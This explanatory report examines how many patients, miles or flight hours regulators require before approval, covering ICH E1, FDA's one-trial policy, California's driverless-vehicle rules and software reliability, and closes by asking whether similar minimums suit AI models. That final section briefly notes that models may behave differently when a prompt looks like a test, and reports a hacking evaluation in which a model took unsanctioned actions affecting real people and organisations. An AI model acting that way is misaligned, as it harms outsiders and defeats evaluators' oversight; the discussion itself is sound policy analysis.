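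Wider use of a drug makes its harms easier to notice, and regulators can act only on harms that someone has noticed. More safety issues among widely used drugs therefore don't imply that testing more people makes a drug more dangerous. Păcurariu, Hoeve and colleagues (2017), in *Is patient exposure preapproval and postapproval a determinant of the timing*, tracked new European drugs from 2012 to 2016. After adjusting for the type of drug and length of treatment, they found no association between exposure before approval and later safety issues. But drugs with more than 1,000 patient-years of use on the market had new safety issues at 2.4 times the rate of less-used drugs (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3).

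Two hypothetical drugs each cause liver failure in 1 user in 5,000. The first treats high blood pressure, and a million people take it after trials in 3,000. The second treats a rare disease, and 2,000 people take it after a trial in 300. On average, the first drug will cause 200 cases after approval, and the second will cause fewer than one. The blood-pressure drug is far more likely to receive a warning or leave the market, even though it was tested in ten times as many people and is no more dangerous to each user.

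Regulators also ask for larger trials when they already suspect a harm, as they did with RotaTeq, so a drug tested in more patients may have been riskier to begin with. Comparisons limited to approved medicines also leave out the drugs that best show the value of testing, such as dilevalol, which FDA turned down after signs of liver injury appeared in its trials.

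## Whether the numbers should be changed

Comparisons of approved drugs cannot show how many patients a company should test a drug in, so proposals to change E1 are based on calculation and judgments about risk. Some critics want more patients studied long-term. Others want more flexible numbers, or would accept small numbers if regulators keep monitoring the drug after approval. In 2026 FDA made a separate change that could shrink safety databases, but it left E1 as it was.

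### Larger groups for long-term treatment

Duijnhoven and colleagues argue that 300 patients treated for six months and 100 for a year are too few to detect long-term harms. They propose moving towards a minimum of 1,000 to 1,500 patients in long-term studies, about as many as E1 now expects in total.

Treating 1,000 patients for a year instead of 100 would help most with harms that begin late. Suppose a drug injures 1 patient in 200, always after the sixth month. Among 100 patients treated for a year, there is a 39% chance of at least one case and about a 1% chance of three or more. Among 1,000 patients, those chances are over 99% and about 88%. Investigators could easily miss the harm in the smaller group, or blame a single case on something else, but they would be unlikely to miss it in the larger group.

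Many companies already treat 1,000 people for a year. Duijnhoven and colleagues found that 25 of the 84 non-orphan medicines for long-term use had more than 1,000 patients treated for at least 12 months. For the later period, Bouwman and colleagues counted 58 of 154, with no usable figure for another 23. A minimum of 1,000 would therefore have required more year-long patients for roughly half to 60% of the recent medicines, depending on those 23, but companies can meet it for common diseases.

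Duijnhoven and colleagues concede that requiring more patients to be tested before approval could delay new medicines, which they think most patients and doctors would not accept. They also note that randomised trials large enough to measure long-term safety accurately are expensive.

The delay may be shorter than expected, because a year's treatment takes a year whether 100 people or 1,000 receive it. The extra time comes mostly from recruiting patients, and a company already giving its drug to 1,500 people can ask many of them to stay on it. The cost is harder to avoid, since every additional patient needs months of visits and blood tests. Without a control group, the larger database would still be poor at revealing an increase in common diseases such as heart attack. A year of treatment also would not reveal a risk that keeps growing after the first year, as natalizumab's did.

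### What a larger trial would save and cost

If a drug caused a fatal reaction in 1 in 2,000 users and a million people took it, about 500 would die. The table compares, for this drug, a safety database of the size E1 expects with one four times as large.

| | 1,500 patients | 6,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one case | 53% | 95% |
| Chance of at least three cases | 4% | 58% |
| Average number of deaths in the trials | 0.75 | 3 |

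If regulators would reject the drug after a single case, the larger database would raise the chance of rejection by 42 percentage points. On average, it would prevent about 210 of the 500 deaths but lead to about two more among trial participants. If regulators needed three cases, the larger database would prevent about 270 deaths, because a database of 1,500 would hardly ever produce three cases.

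But nobody knows beforehand which drugs have such a reaction. If, for illustration, one new drug in ten did, companies would have to enlarge ten programmes to catch one dangerous drug, and the average number of deaths prevented would fall to about 21 per drug. Monitoring after approval would reduce that number further. If doctors recognised the reaction after 200,000 people had taken the drug, 100 would have died instead of 500, and the larger database would prevent only about four deaths per drug.

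The cost is also a rough estimate. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) puts the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. If testing another 4,500 people took three more of these trials, it would cost $90 million to $450 million per drug. That is about $4 million to $21 million for each death prevented if the extra testing prevents 21 deaths, and five times as much if it prevents four. A simple trial that recorded only deaths and hospital admissions might cost much less.

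The harm from delay can outweigh all of this. Suppose the larger programme postpones approval by a year, in which 300,000 people would have taken the drug. If the drug prevents one more death per 1,000 users a year than existing treatments do, the delay leads to 300 more deaths. Preventing one more death per 14,000 users would be enough to cancel out a saving of 21 lives. Most drugs covered by E1 don't save lives in this way, because they treat conditions that aren't life-threatening. Patients usually lose a year of better relief from pain or itching, which is hard to weigh against a small number of deaths. They lose very little if a new painkiller is much like five others already on sale.

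The calculation therefore gives little support for requiring the same larger number of patients for every drug. It supports testing more patients when many people will take the drug and good treatments already exist, which is close to FDA's reasoning about diabetes drugs.

### Rare diseases and gene therapies

In a concept note of September 2025, CIOMS made a different complaint, that E1 is too rigid for some of the newest treatments. Spinal muscular atrophy type 1, which destroys the nerves that control an infant's muscles, is so rare that no company could enrol 1,500 patients. With individualised cancer vaccines, the problem is that the manufacturer designs each one for the mutations in a single patient's tumour, so a database that pools the patients combines data on many different products.

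The length of exposure means little for some treatments. In CAR-T therapy, doctors take a patient's immune cells, alter them to attack a cancer and return them to the body. The cells can persist long after the infusion, and some patients have later developed a second cancer. E1 describes a group of patients treated for a year, which has no obvious equivalent in CAR-T therapy.

E1 already addresses part of this complaint by accepting fewer patients when the disease is rare. Several of the concept note's examples also fall outside the guideline, which covers long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. Spinal muscular atrophy type 1 is usually fatal in early childhood without treatment, the CAR-T therapies in the note treat cancer, and a single infusion is not long-term treatment by E1's definition. Regulators regularly approve orphan medicines tested in a few hundred people,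 so they evidently do not treat 1,500 as a barrier.

CIOMS is more persuasive about what E1 leaves out. The guideline has no criteria for deciding which products need years of follow-up, or how long the follow-up should last. Authorities commonly require more than 15 years for gene therapies, but CIOMS found no general rule behind such decisions, and the requirements differ between regions.

The concept note also points out that successful treatment can create a need for long-term data. People with HIV now live long enough on antiretroviral drugs to be at risk of heart disease, and some children with once-fatal diseases reach adulthood. A medicine approved for a deadly condition on the basis of a small trial may become a lifelong treatment. E1 applies only at the time of approval, so it does not prompt anyone to reassess the medicine when this happens.

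More flexible rules would not make small trials more informative. If 40 people receive a gene therapy and none develops leukaemia, the true risk could still be as high as 7%. Following them for 15 years would give late cancers time to appear, but it would not increase the number of patients.

Bouwman and colleagues propose separate guidelines for conventional drugs, vaccines, and gene and cell therapies. They would also add a recommendation to E1 that companies study a medicine further after approval if it falls short of the thresholds. This would keep a common standard for ordinary drugs without blocking treatments for rare diseases. Regulators already do something similar, since medicines tested in fewer than 1,000 people were more likely to come with a commitment to further safety research.

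CIOMS has set up an expert group, Working Group XVII, to write guidance on long-term safety. The group met twice in June 2026, according to CIOMS's *Newsletter # 54* (2026). Both of its subgroups reported substantial progress on draft chapters, and several sections were ready for members to review. According to its concept note, the group plans to produce a set of case studies and a framework for deciding when a product needs long-term monitoring and of what kind. The framework would be advisory, because CIOMS is not a regulator and only ICH can revise E1.

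### Relying on monitoring after approval

Some harms are too rare for any practical trial to detect reliably. If a drug harms 1 user in 100,000, a trial in which 6,000 people take it has a 6% chance of including a case, but a million users would have about ten. It can therefore make sense to approve a drug after testing it in a modest number of patients and learn about rarer harms once it is in use, which is the reasoning behind Japan's lower total in E1.

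Regulators now have better tools for monitoring a drug's safety after approval than they had in 1994. Since 2005, companies applying for approval in the EU have had to submit a risk management plan, which lists a medicine's known and possible risks, the gaps in the data and the steps the company will take to fill them. A law that took effect in 2012 made it easier for European regulators to require further safety studies. In the United States, the FDA's Sentinel project searches anonymised health records for events that are unexpectedly common among users of a drug. Bouwman and colleagues examined 498 medicines and found that 410 had plans for more than routine monitoring.

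Much routine monitoring still depends on doctors and patients reporting suspected side effects. CIOMS lists several weaknesses of these reports, including that many cases go unreported, the quality varies, and nobody knows how many people took the drug without harm. Duijnhoven and colleagues add that reporting works for rare reactions but not for common illnesses that take a long time to develop. For example, if a 70-year-old with diabetes has a heart attack, the doctor has little reason to suspect their medication.

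A formal study can compare users with similar people who do not take the drug, but only if the company completes it. Duijnhoven and colleagues cite American reviews which found that companies were often slow to start and finish the studies FDA had required, and sometimes made no progress. EMA's review of European studies was more favourable, though it counted starting a study as progress. These reviews are more than a decade old, so they are weak evidence of how companies perform today.

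Even a completed study may leave it unclear whether the drug caused the harm. Doctors may prescribe a new diabetes drug mainly to patients whose disease is hard to control, and who would have more heart attacks on any treatment. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but not reliably for those they haven't. A randomised trial avoids this problem, but is harder to run once a drug is on sale, because patients can get the drug without risking a placebo.

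Duijnhoven and colleagues discuss adaptive licensing as a possible solution. A regulator would approve a medicine on less evidence, but the approval would last only if further research supported it. For the drug with the fatal reaction, the regulator could allow sales to 100,000 people while the company enlarged its trials from 1,500 patients to 6,000. About 50 users would die in that time, compared with 500 if a million people took it, and patients who needed the drug would not have to wait for the full trial. But the regulator would have to be willing to withdraw a medicine when the company failed to finish the research, even if patients felt it was helping them.

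### How often problems appear after approval

A 2017 study by Downing and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* followed 222 drugs and biological products that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. After approval, 71 of them (32%) had at least one significant safety event. The 123 events were 61 new boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety announcements and three withdrawals. For the affected products, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

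This does not mean that FDA should have rejected a third of its new drugs, since a boxed warning often lets doctors keep prescribing a medicine without giving it to the patients most at risk. The events are also evidence that monitoring finds problems. But several hundred thousand people could take a popular drug within four years, and some harms take longer than that to recognise. FDA approved Ozempic in December 2017 and required the warning about the eye condition NAION almost nine years later.

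Bouwman and colleagues found only one safety withdrawal in their European data and take this as a sign that monitoring has been adequate. But withdrawals made up just 3 of the 123 American safety events, so a study that counted only withdrawals would have missed 98% of the events.

The researchers also recorded what monitoring companies had planned at approval, not whether they carried it out. They mention for comparison that 19 medicines left the EU market for safety reasons between 2002 and 2011, but the difference may not mean that monitoring has improved, because their own count covers only medicines approved through the centralised procedure from 2011 onwards, many of which had been on sale for just a few years.

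The one withdrawal, of the skin gel ingenol mebutate, is mixed evidence about monitoring. The trial that the company had promised at approval exposed the problem, but regulators did not suspend the gel until more than seven years after they authorised it. A better test of monitoring would be how many patients each harm had affected before regulators acted, and how many of the required studies finished on time.

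### One pivotal trial instead of two

The FDA's change concerns how companies show that a drug works. In February 2026, Martin Makary, then the agency's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced that the FDA would normally require one pivotal trial instead of two. The company must also supply confirmatory evidence, such as results in a related disease or from similar drugs. US law had allowed approval on this basis since 1997. According to the trade news site BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the American market in 2020 did so with a single pivotal trial.

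The usual argument for two trials is that a drug can appear to work in one by chance. By the conventional standard, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial. The chance that it appears to work in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic, but they think it matters less now that researchers often understand how a drug acts and can check that it affects its biological target. They also argue that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, and that dropping the second saves money and years of work.

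None of these arguments deals with rare harms. A second trial makes a false claim of benefit less likely, and it also adds patients to the safety database. If 300 people take a drug in early trials and 600 take it in each of two pivotal trials, the database covers 1,500 people. Without the second pivotal trial, it would cover 900. The chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000 would fall from 78% to 59%, and if no case appeared, the upper limit on the harm's rate would rise from 1 in 500 to 1 in 300.

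The change will probably matter little for cancer drugs, most of which FDA already approves on a single trial. BioPharma Dive reports that the analyst Andrew Tsai expects it to help companies working on eye disease, psychiatry, immunology and cardiology. Many drugs in those fields are for long-term use, so E1 often applies to them. An interviewee in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* warned that for diabetes or high cholesterol, even one large trial might not show all of a drug's benefits and risks.

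However, safety databases need not shrink. One trial with 1,200 people on the drug contributes as many patients as two with 600 each, and a company that relies on one trial has good reason to make it large. E1's numbers still apply. Relying on one trial is still risky because if it excludes people with kidney disease or omits a useful blood test, there is no second trial with a different design to make up for it.

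FDA has since put the policy into draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, which the US health department announced on 22 June 2026. Under the draft, a second trial may be appropriate if the first "is not sufficient to support a reliable safety and benefit-risk assessment", though the company can propose a different single trial instead. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that companies may need a larger, longer or additional trial to build an adequate safety database. Arnold & Porter, another law firm, concludes in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that FDA appears to regard such cases as exceptions.

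The policy has so far outlasted the officials who announced it. Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, and Prasad has also left. Before the draft appeared, Turow (2026), in *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, thought that the agency might return to requiring two trials in most cases. In July, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas told a member of Congress that two other journal articles by Makary and Prasad, on CAR-T therapies and individualised treatments, were not FDA policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). The one-trial default is more secure than those policies because a draft guidance supports it.

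Public comments on the draft closed on 22 September, and FDA's website still describes it as a draft. According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, Diamantas is now leaving too, and Sara Brenner will return as acting commissioner. *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a 3 December column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader, still treats one trial as FDA's standard. A new commissioner could reverse that standard, since even final guidance would not bind the agency.

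Prasad and Makary promised to introduce the new default alongside an effort to collect robust data on all drugs and devices after approval. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said this effort would be important but that their article gave no details. An industry source in the same report said faster development would be bad policy if it led to more safety problems, and hoped the government would then reverse the change or add controls. It will take years to learn whether the change leads to more safety problems, because companies had planned many of the trials under way in 2026 before the announcement, and safety problems typically come to light several years after a drug goes on sale.

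## Fixed amounts of testing for vehicles, aircraft and software

Some regulators set minimum amounts of testing for machines too. California counts the miles a self-driving vehicle has covered, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts the hours a new type of aircraft has flown. Like E1's patient numbers, these minimums are large enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. A manufacturer can also change a machine's software after the test, a difficulty that does not arise with E1.

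### California's minimum test miles

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. A company must test its vehicles first with a safety driver who can take over at any moment, then with nobody in the driver's seat, before it can apply to use them commercially, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Previously, a company could apply for a commercial permit without ever having held a testing permit, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*.

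The table gives the minimum mileage required before each step. The figures for driverless testing come from the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, and those for commercial use come from its *Order to Adopt*.

| Step | Cars and other light vehicles | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles | 10,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
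| Commercial use without a driver | Another 50,000 | Another 10,000 | Another 500,000 |
| Expanding an existing permit, for example to a new area | 25,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

Companies testing cars must drive all the required miles on public roads in California. Truck developers can drive up to four-fifths of theirs elsewhere, so only 200,000 of the million miles a driverless truck needs before commercial use must be in California, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

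California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains both distances. The DMV took the 50,000 miles from the test data of companies that already had driverless permits. It based the truck figure on the mileage that developers had covered in other jurisdictions, and noted that trucks travel faster and farther than cars. It did not name any crash rate that these distances would rule out. E1's total of 1,500 patients may have a similar origin.

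As well as mileage, the DMV requires a company to describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Automated driving has no single safety standard, as the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* acknowledges, so each company explains which standards and methods it used. The DMV then decides whether the vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define, according to Covington.

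Companies must also report collisions and episodes of hard braking. Hard braking is much more common than fatal crashes, so it could give an early warning, as abnormal blood tests do for severe liver injury, but only if it predicts crashes. The DMV has stopped collecting counts of how often the automation was switched off during testing, another supposed warning sign, because many switch-offs were routine or precautionary.

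### How many miles would be enough

In 2016, two researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's rate was no higher:

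n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the rule of three with miles in place of patients, since 3/0.0000000109 is also about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A single death would end a fleet's death-free record, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed for fleets that do have accidents. The second row of this table gives the mileage needed to measure a rate to within 20%. The third gives the mileage needed for an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers if its true rate is 20% lower than theirs.

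| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

California's minimum for cars is far below all of these. At the human rate, a car would have about 0.1 reported crashes in 50,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often as a human driver would still have a 39% chance of covering that distance without a crash. The true risk is even harder to measure in the first stage of testing, because the safety driver prevents some crashes. The minimum is better understood as a check that the company has some experience on the roads it wants to use.

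One objection to RAND's calculation is that 100 cars is a very small fleet. A December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. This is correct, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has probably already put them on sale, so the evidence would come too late to inform that decision. The rarest side effects of drugs are likewise found only after approval.

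### What the largest fleets have shown

Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 127 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by September 2025. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about 1.4 people would die over that distance, so even a record without deaths would have been weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer. The record also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human rate includes every road death, whoever was at fault.

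Less severe crashes are common enough to compare with those of human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, studied the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected from human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

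Other explanations are harder to rule out. The human rates come from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the researchers had to adjust for this. Their employer also has an interest in the result. Still, this is much better evidence of safety than any fixed minimum of test miles has produced, and Waymo could collect it only because regulators had already allowed its cars on the road.

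### Test flights and other evidence about aircraft

The FAA requires at least 300 hours of flying to test the function and reliability of an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine, and at least 150 hours for other aircraft, under section 21.35 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). The tests must give "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and work properly. ARSA (2025), a training document for aircraft repair businesses, stresses that reasonable assurance does not mean technical certainty.

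Britain has the same two figures, but the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* exempts all aeroplanes weighing up to 2,722 kilograms (about 6,000 pounds). The United States once had a similar exemption, but the Federal Aviation Administration's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011) extended the tests to small turbine-powered aeroplanes.

If an aircraft flies 300 hours without a particular failure, the rule of three implies only that the failure happens less than about once in 100 hours. For airliners, regulators conventionally expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by flying, one aircraft would have to fly for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without such a failure. The required flights can therefore expose a sticking valve or an unreliable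 pump, but they provide almost no direct evidence about fatal failures.

Certification relies on other evidence for those. Engineers test parts separately, often under harsher conditions than the parts will meet in service. eCFR's *Endurance test* requires a piston engine to run for 150 hours, and a turbine engine must run for at least as long, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Before an airline uses a type of aeroplane not yet proven for its kind of operation, eCFR's *Aircraft proving tests* also requires at least 100 hours of proving tests, including flights into airports on the airline's routes.

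Engineers also calculate how often several parts will fail together. Suppose an aircraft can fly safely with either of two control systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can support this figure without 10 billion hours of flight, because each system fails often enough for them to measure its failure rate. But the calculation doesn't hold if the two systems share a weakness, such as a common power supply.

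### Why software is harder

Software fails when it runs into a situation that its designers handled wrongly, not because it wears out. Every copy fails the same way in that situation, so a second computer running the same program protects against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the program.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software met aviation's reliability standard. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take over a century.

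They also rejected the idea of having separate teams write different versions of the program and using all of them on the aircraft. Engineers could multiply the versions' failure rates, as they do for the two control systems, only if the versions failed independently, and programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions written separately from the same specification failed together far more often than independence would predict. To find out how often two versions fail together, engineers would have to test the combination, which brings back the original problem.

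Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), partly by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose a program has run for time t without failing, and it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ. If every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the updated probability density for λ is te^(−λt). The chance of running for a further time s without failure is the average of e^(−λs) over that distribution:

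chance of no failure in a further time s = t/(t + s)

Setting s equal to t gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has about an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 99% chance of getting through a ten-hour flight, which means that one flight in a hundred would end in failure. To bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, the program would need about a billion hours without failure.

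The even chance depends on what the assessor believed at the start. Another standard way of expressing ignorance gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance to 71%, a modest difference compared with the gap between 1,000 hours and a billion. The same arithmetic applies to drugs. If none of 100 patients has a certain reaction, there is about an even chance that none of the next 100 will.

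Neither paper claims that testing software is useless. Suppose a chemical plant's shutdown system can fail in no more than 1 of every 10,000 emergencies. About 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would show with 95% confidence that it meets this requirement, and a computer could run them in a reasonable time. But the simulated emergencies would have to resemble real ones. If they all assumed working sensors, they would not test how the software responds to a broken one.

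### What happens after an update

A program's test results apply to the version that engineers tested. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but the company updates the software ten times along the way, so that each of the 11 versions covers 25 million miles. If the versions are similar enough to treat as one system, the upper limit on the death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the latest version counts as a new system, its upper limit is 12 per 100 million miles. The right limit is probably somewhere between the two, but it can't be determined from the mileage alone.

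Drug regulators rarely face this problem on the same scale. A tablet approved in 2010 usually contains the same active ingredient today, so evidence about it can accumulate for decades. A car company may update its software many times a year, often to fix a danger it has just discovered.

In California, a company needs an amended commercial permit before it makes any of seven changes, such as operating in a new area, adding a vehicle model or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. To get one, it must submit an updated safety case and meet the test mileage in the last row of the first table. A software update doesn't trigger these requirements unless it makes one of the seven changes.

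An earlier draft of the California DMV's regulations would have required companies testing vehicles to submit a modified safety case within ten business days. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that the department dropped this requirement after objections that it was unclear which changes were important enough to report and that reporting all of them would be burdensome. The DMV does ask for the software version on its testing application forms so that it can track risks by version.

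Requiring the full 275 million miles again after every update would not solve the problem, because RAND's fleet of 100 cars would take 12.5 years to drive them, and the older and possibly more dangerous version would stay in use during that time. The fleet could drive 50,000 miles in less than a day, but the result would show very little.

Relying on the old record can also be dangerous. Boeing's 737 MAX was a modified version of an airliner that had flown for many millions of hours over decades, but it had new software that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor. When that sensor gave false readings, pilots on two flights lost control, and 346 people died in the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019.

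### Prior evidence, simulation and staged permits

A company can reduce the testing it needs after an update if it has good evidence about what the update changed. Suppose experience shows that one update in ten introduces a fault that causes a serious crash every million miles. After 3 million miles without such a crash, the chance that the latest update has the fault falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If the fault would cause a crash only once in 100 million miles, the same 3 million miles would lower the chance only to 9.7%.

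Littlewood and Strigini saw this as the main weakness of relying on prior evidence. If an assessor thinks a program's failure rate is equally likely to be once in 100,000 hours or once in a billion, 1,000 hours without failure lowers the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to 49.8%. An assessor who is confident in the better rate after the test must have been confident before it began. That confidence might come from a mathematical proof or the quality of the design work, which can be good evidence but is hard to turn into a probability.

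Companies can simulate far more miles than they can drive, and at lower cost. They can run each new version of the software through situations recorded on real roads, including every crash their cars have had, and check whether it now responds correctly. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation as one supplement to road testing. California accepts it as support for an updated safety case but still requires companies to drive the minimum miles on public roads. This seems sensible, because a simulator contains only the hazards its designers know about. If the simulation includes no flooded roads, even a billion simulated miles would provide no evidence about how the car behaves on one.

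Staged permits limit how many people an undetected fault can harm. A company that wants to expand driverless testing to a new area in California must first test there with a safety driver. After approving commercial use, the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, operating area or hours if problems appear. But a commercial permit has no expiry date, and the rules don't require the DMV to review the evidence again at a set mileage before a fleet grows.

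Regulators could detect a dangerous vehicle at a scheduled review long before the death rate became clear. If a fleet had ten times the human rate of both deaths and injuries, 10 million miles would produce about one death on average but 77 reported injuries, compared with about eight for human drivers. Regulators could then stop the fleet from growing. Kalra and Paddock proposed this kind of regulation, in which evidence from pilot projects is used at scheduled reviews to change the safety requirements. Their supporting citations included a paper on adaptive licensing of drugs.

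## Whether an exposure minimum could work for AI models

AI models are software, so the limits of testing aircraft and vehicle software apply to them too. A model is much cheaper to test than a car because a developer can run it a million times on a computer. But people use the same model for almost anything, some of them try to make it fail, and it may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. A minimum like E1's would therefore work better as a common way of reporting what a set of tests could have detected than as a threshold for calling a model safe.

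### What would stand for a patient

Language models generate text in response to a request, and agents are language models that can also act, for instance by running programs or using websites. If the model corresponds to the drug, the closest equivalent to a patient is a single test in which the model handles one conversation or task.

| In E1 | Nearest equivalent for an AI model | Where the match fails |
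|---|---|---|
| A patient | One conversation or task | Thousands of tests can be near copies of each other |
| The dose intended for clinical use | The version, instructions, tools and safeguards that customers will get | Developers and customers often change these after testing |
| Months of treatment | The length of a single conversation or task | Nobody knows what length corresponds to six months |
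| The people who will take the drug | Everything that users will ask the model to do | Some users try to cause failures, and new uses keep appearing |
| An adverse event | A harmful answer, or an action that nobody authorised | Often there is no equivalent of a blood test to confirm it |
| The background rate | How often the same harm happens without the model, or with an older one | Few people record such harms |

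Test runs are least like patients in how much they vary. Patients who take the same tablet have different livers, diets and other illnesses, while runs of the same request differ only because of randomness in how the model generates text. A developer could reach 1,500 tests by running 1,500 different requests once each, or 15 requests 100 times each. Repeating 15 requests would measure the model's behavior in those situations well but reveal almost nothing about its behavior in others.

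The equivalent of the dose also has to be chosen carefully. Developers often switch off a model's safeguards when they test its hacking ability. Finding no problems in such a test would be informative, like finding none in patients who took more than the proposed dose. But a failure rate measured without safeguards is a poor guide to the rate customers will see.

A rate per conversation can also make the risk to each user look smaller than it is. If a model gives a harmful answer in 1 of 10,000 conversations, someone who has 500 conversations a year has about a 5% chance of receiving at least one. E1's thresholds are risks per patient over a period, so the 5% is the figure to compare with them.

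### Proposals to approve AI like drugs

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports that by 2023, industry leaders and regulators were both calling for stronger checks on AI before it reached the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew lessons from the FDA for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on.

In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define this kind of regulation as a minimum amount of testing combined with a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They discuss what such a minimum would need to work, rather than how large it should be. It suits drugs well because the product is an identifiable molecule and its makers register their trials, so the regulator knows that testing has taken place. Regulators also know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can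 expect enough cases for ordinary statistics to apply.

The most advanced AI models meet few of these conditions so far. A customer can train a model further or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. The list of possible harms is also open-ended. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which left out a severe enough fall in house prices because nobody had imagined one. Someone could also steal and use a model that a regulator had refused to approve, whereas a rejected drug goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, however. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that regulators could probably detect it, and testing methods may improve.

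The AI Now Institute (2024) argued that the FDA's approach fits specific applications better than foundation models. This seems right for a testing minimum. A model that only checks prescriptions for pharmacists has a known group of users and a fairly short list of serious errors, so its developer could draw test cases from real prescriptions. Nobody can draw a comparable sample of what people will ask a general-purpose model.

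*Certified Safe* (2024) favours seriously considering approval for frontier models, but lists seven recommendations to carry out first, three of them urgent. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that requiring a licence for a tool that generates speech looks like unconstitutional censorship in advance, and prefers voluntary testing and shared standards. A minimum modelled on E1 could be a voluntary standard, since E1 is only a recommendation.

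### Why a minimum might help

Testing a drug in 1,500 more patients takes months and costs millions of dollars, while running a model on 1,500 more short requests may take minutes. Control groups are also easier to run, because a developer can give two versions of a model exactly the same test, and neither retains anything from earlier tests. Detecting a doubling of a 1-in-1,000 harm takes about 23,500 patients per group, but a developer could send that many requests to each of two models, one old and one new, in an afternoon.

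A stated minimum would also make safety claims easier to compare. Two developers could both report no failures, but if one ran 40 tests and the other ran 40,000, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 7.5% for the first and 0.0075% for the second. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies have a reason to test more when a regulator's standard is higher than their own.

Tests of AI models usually harm nobody, but there are exceptions. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had left internet access on, as was then its usual practice. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK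 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A rule requiring thousands of such tests would also need to require secure places to run them.

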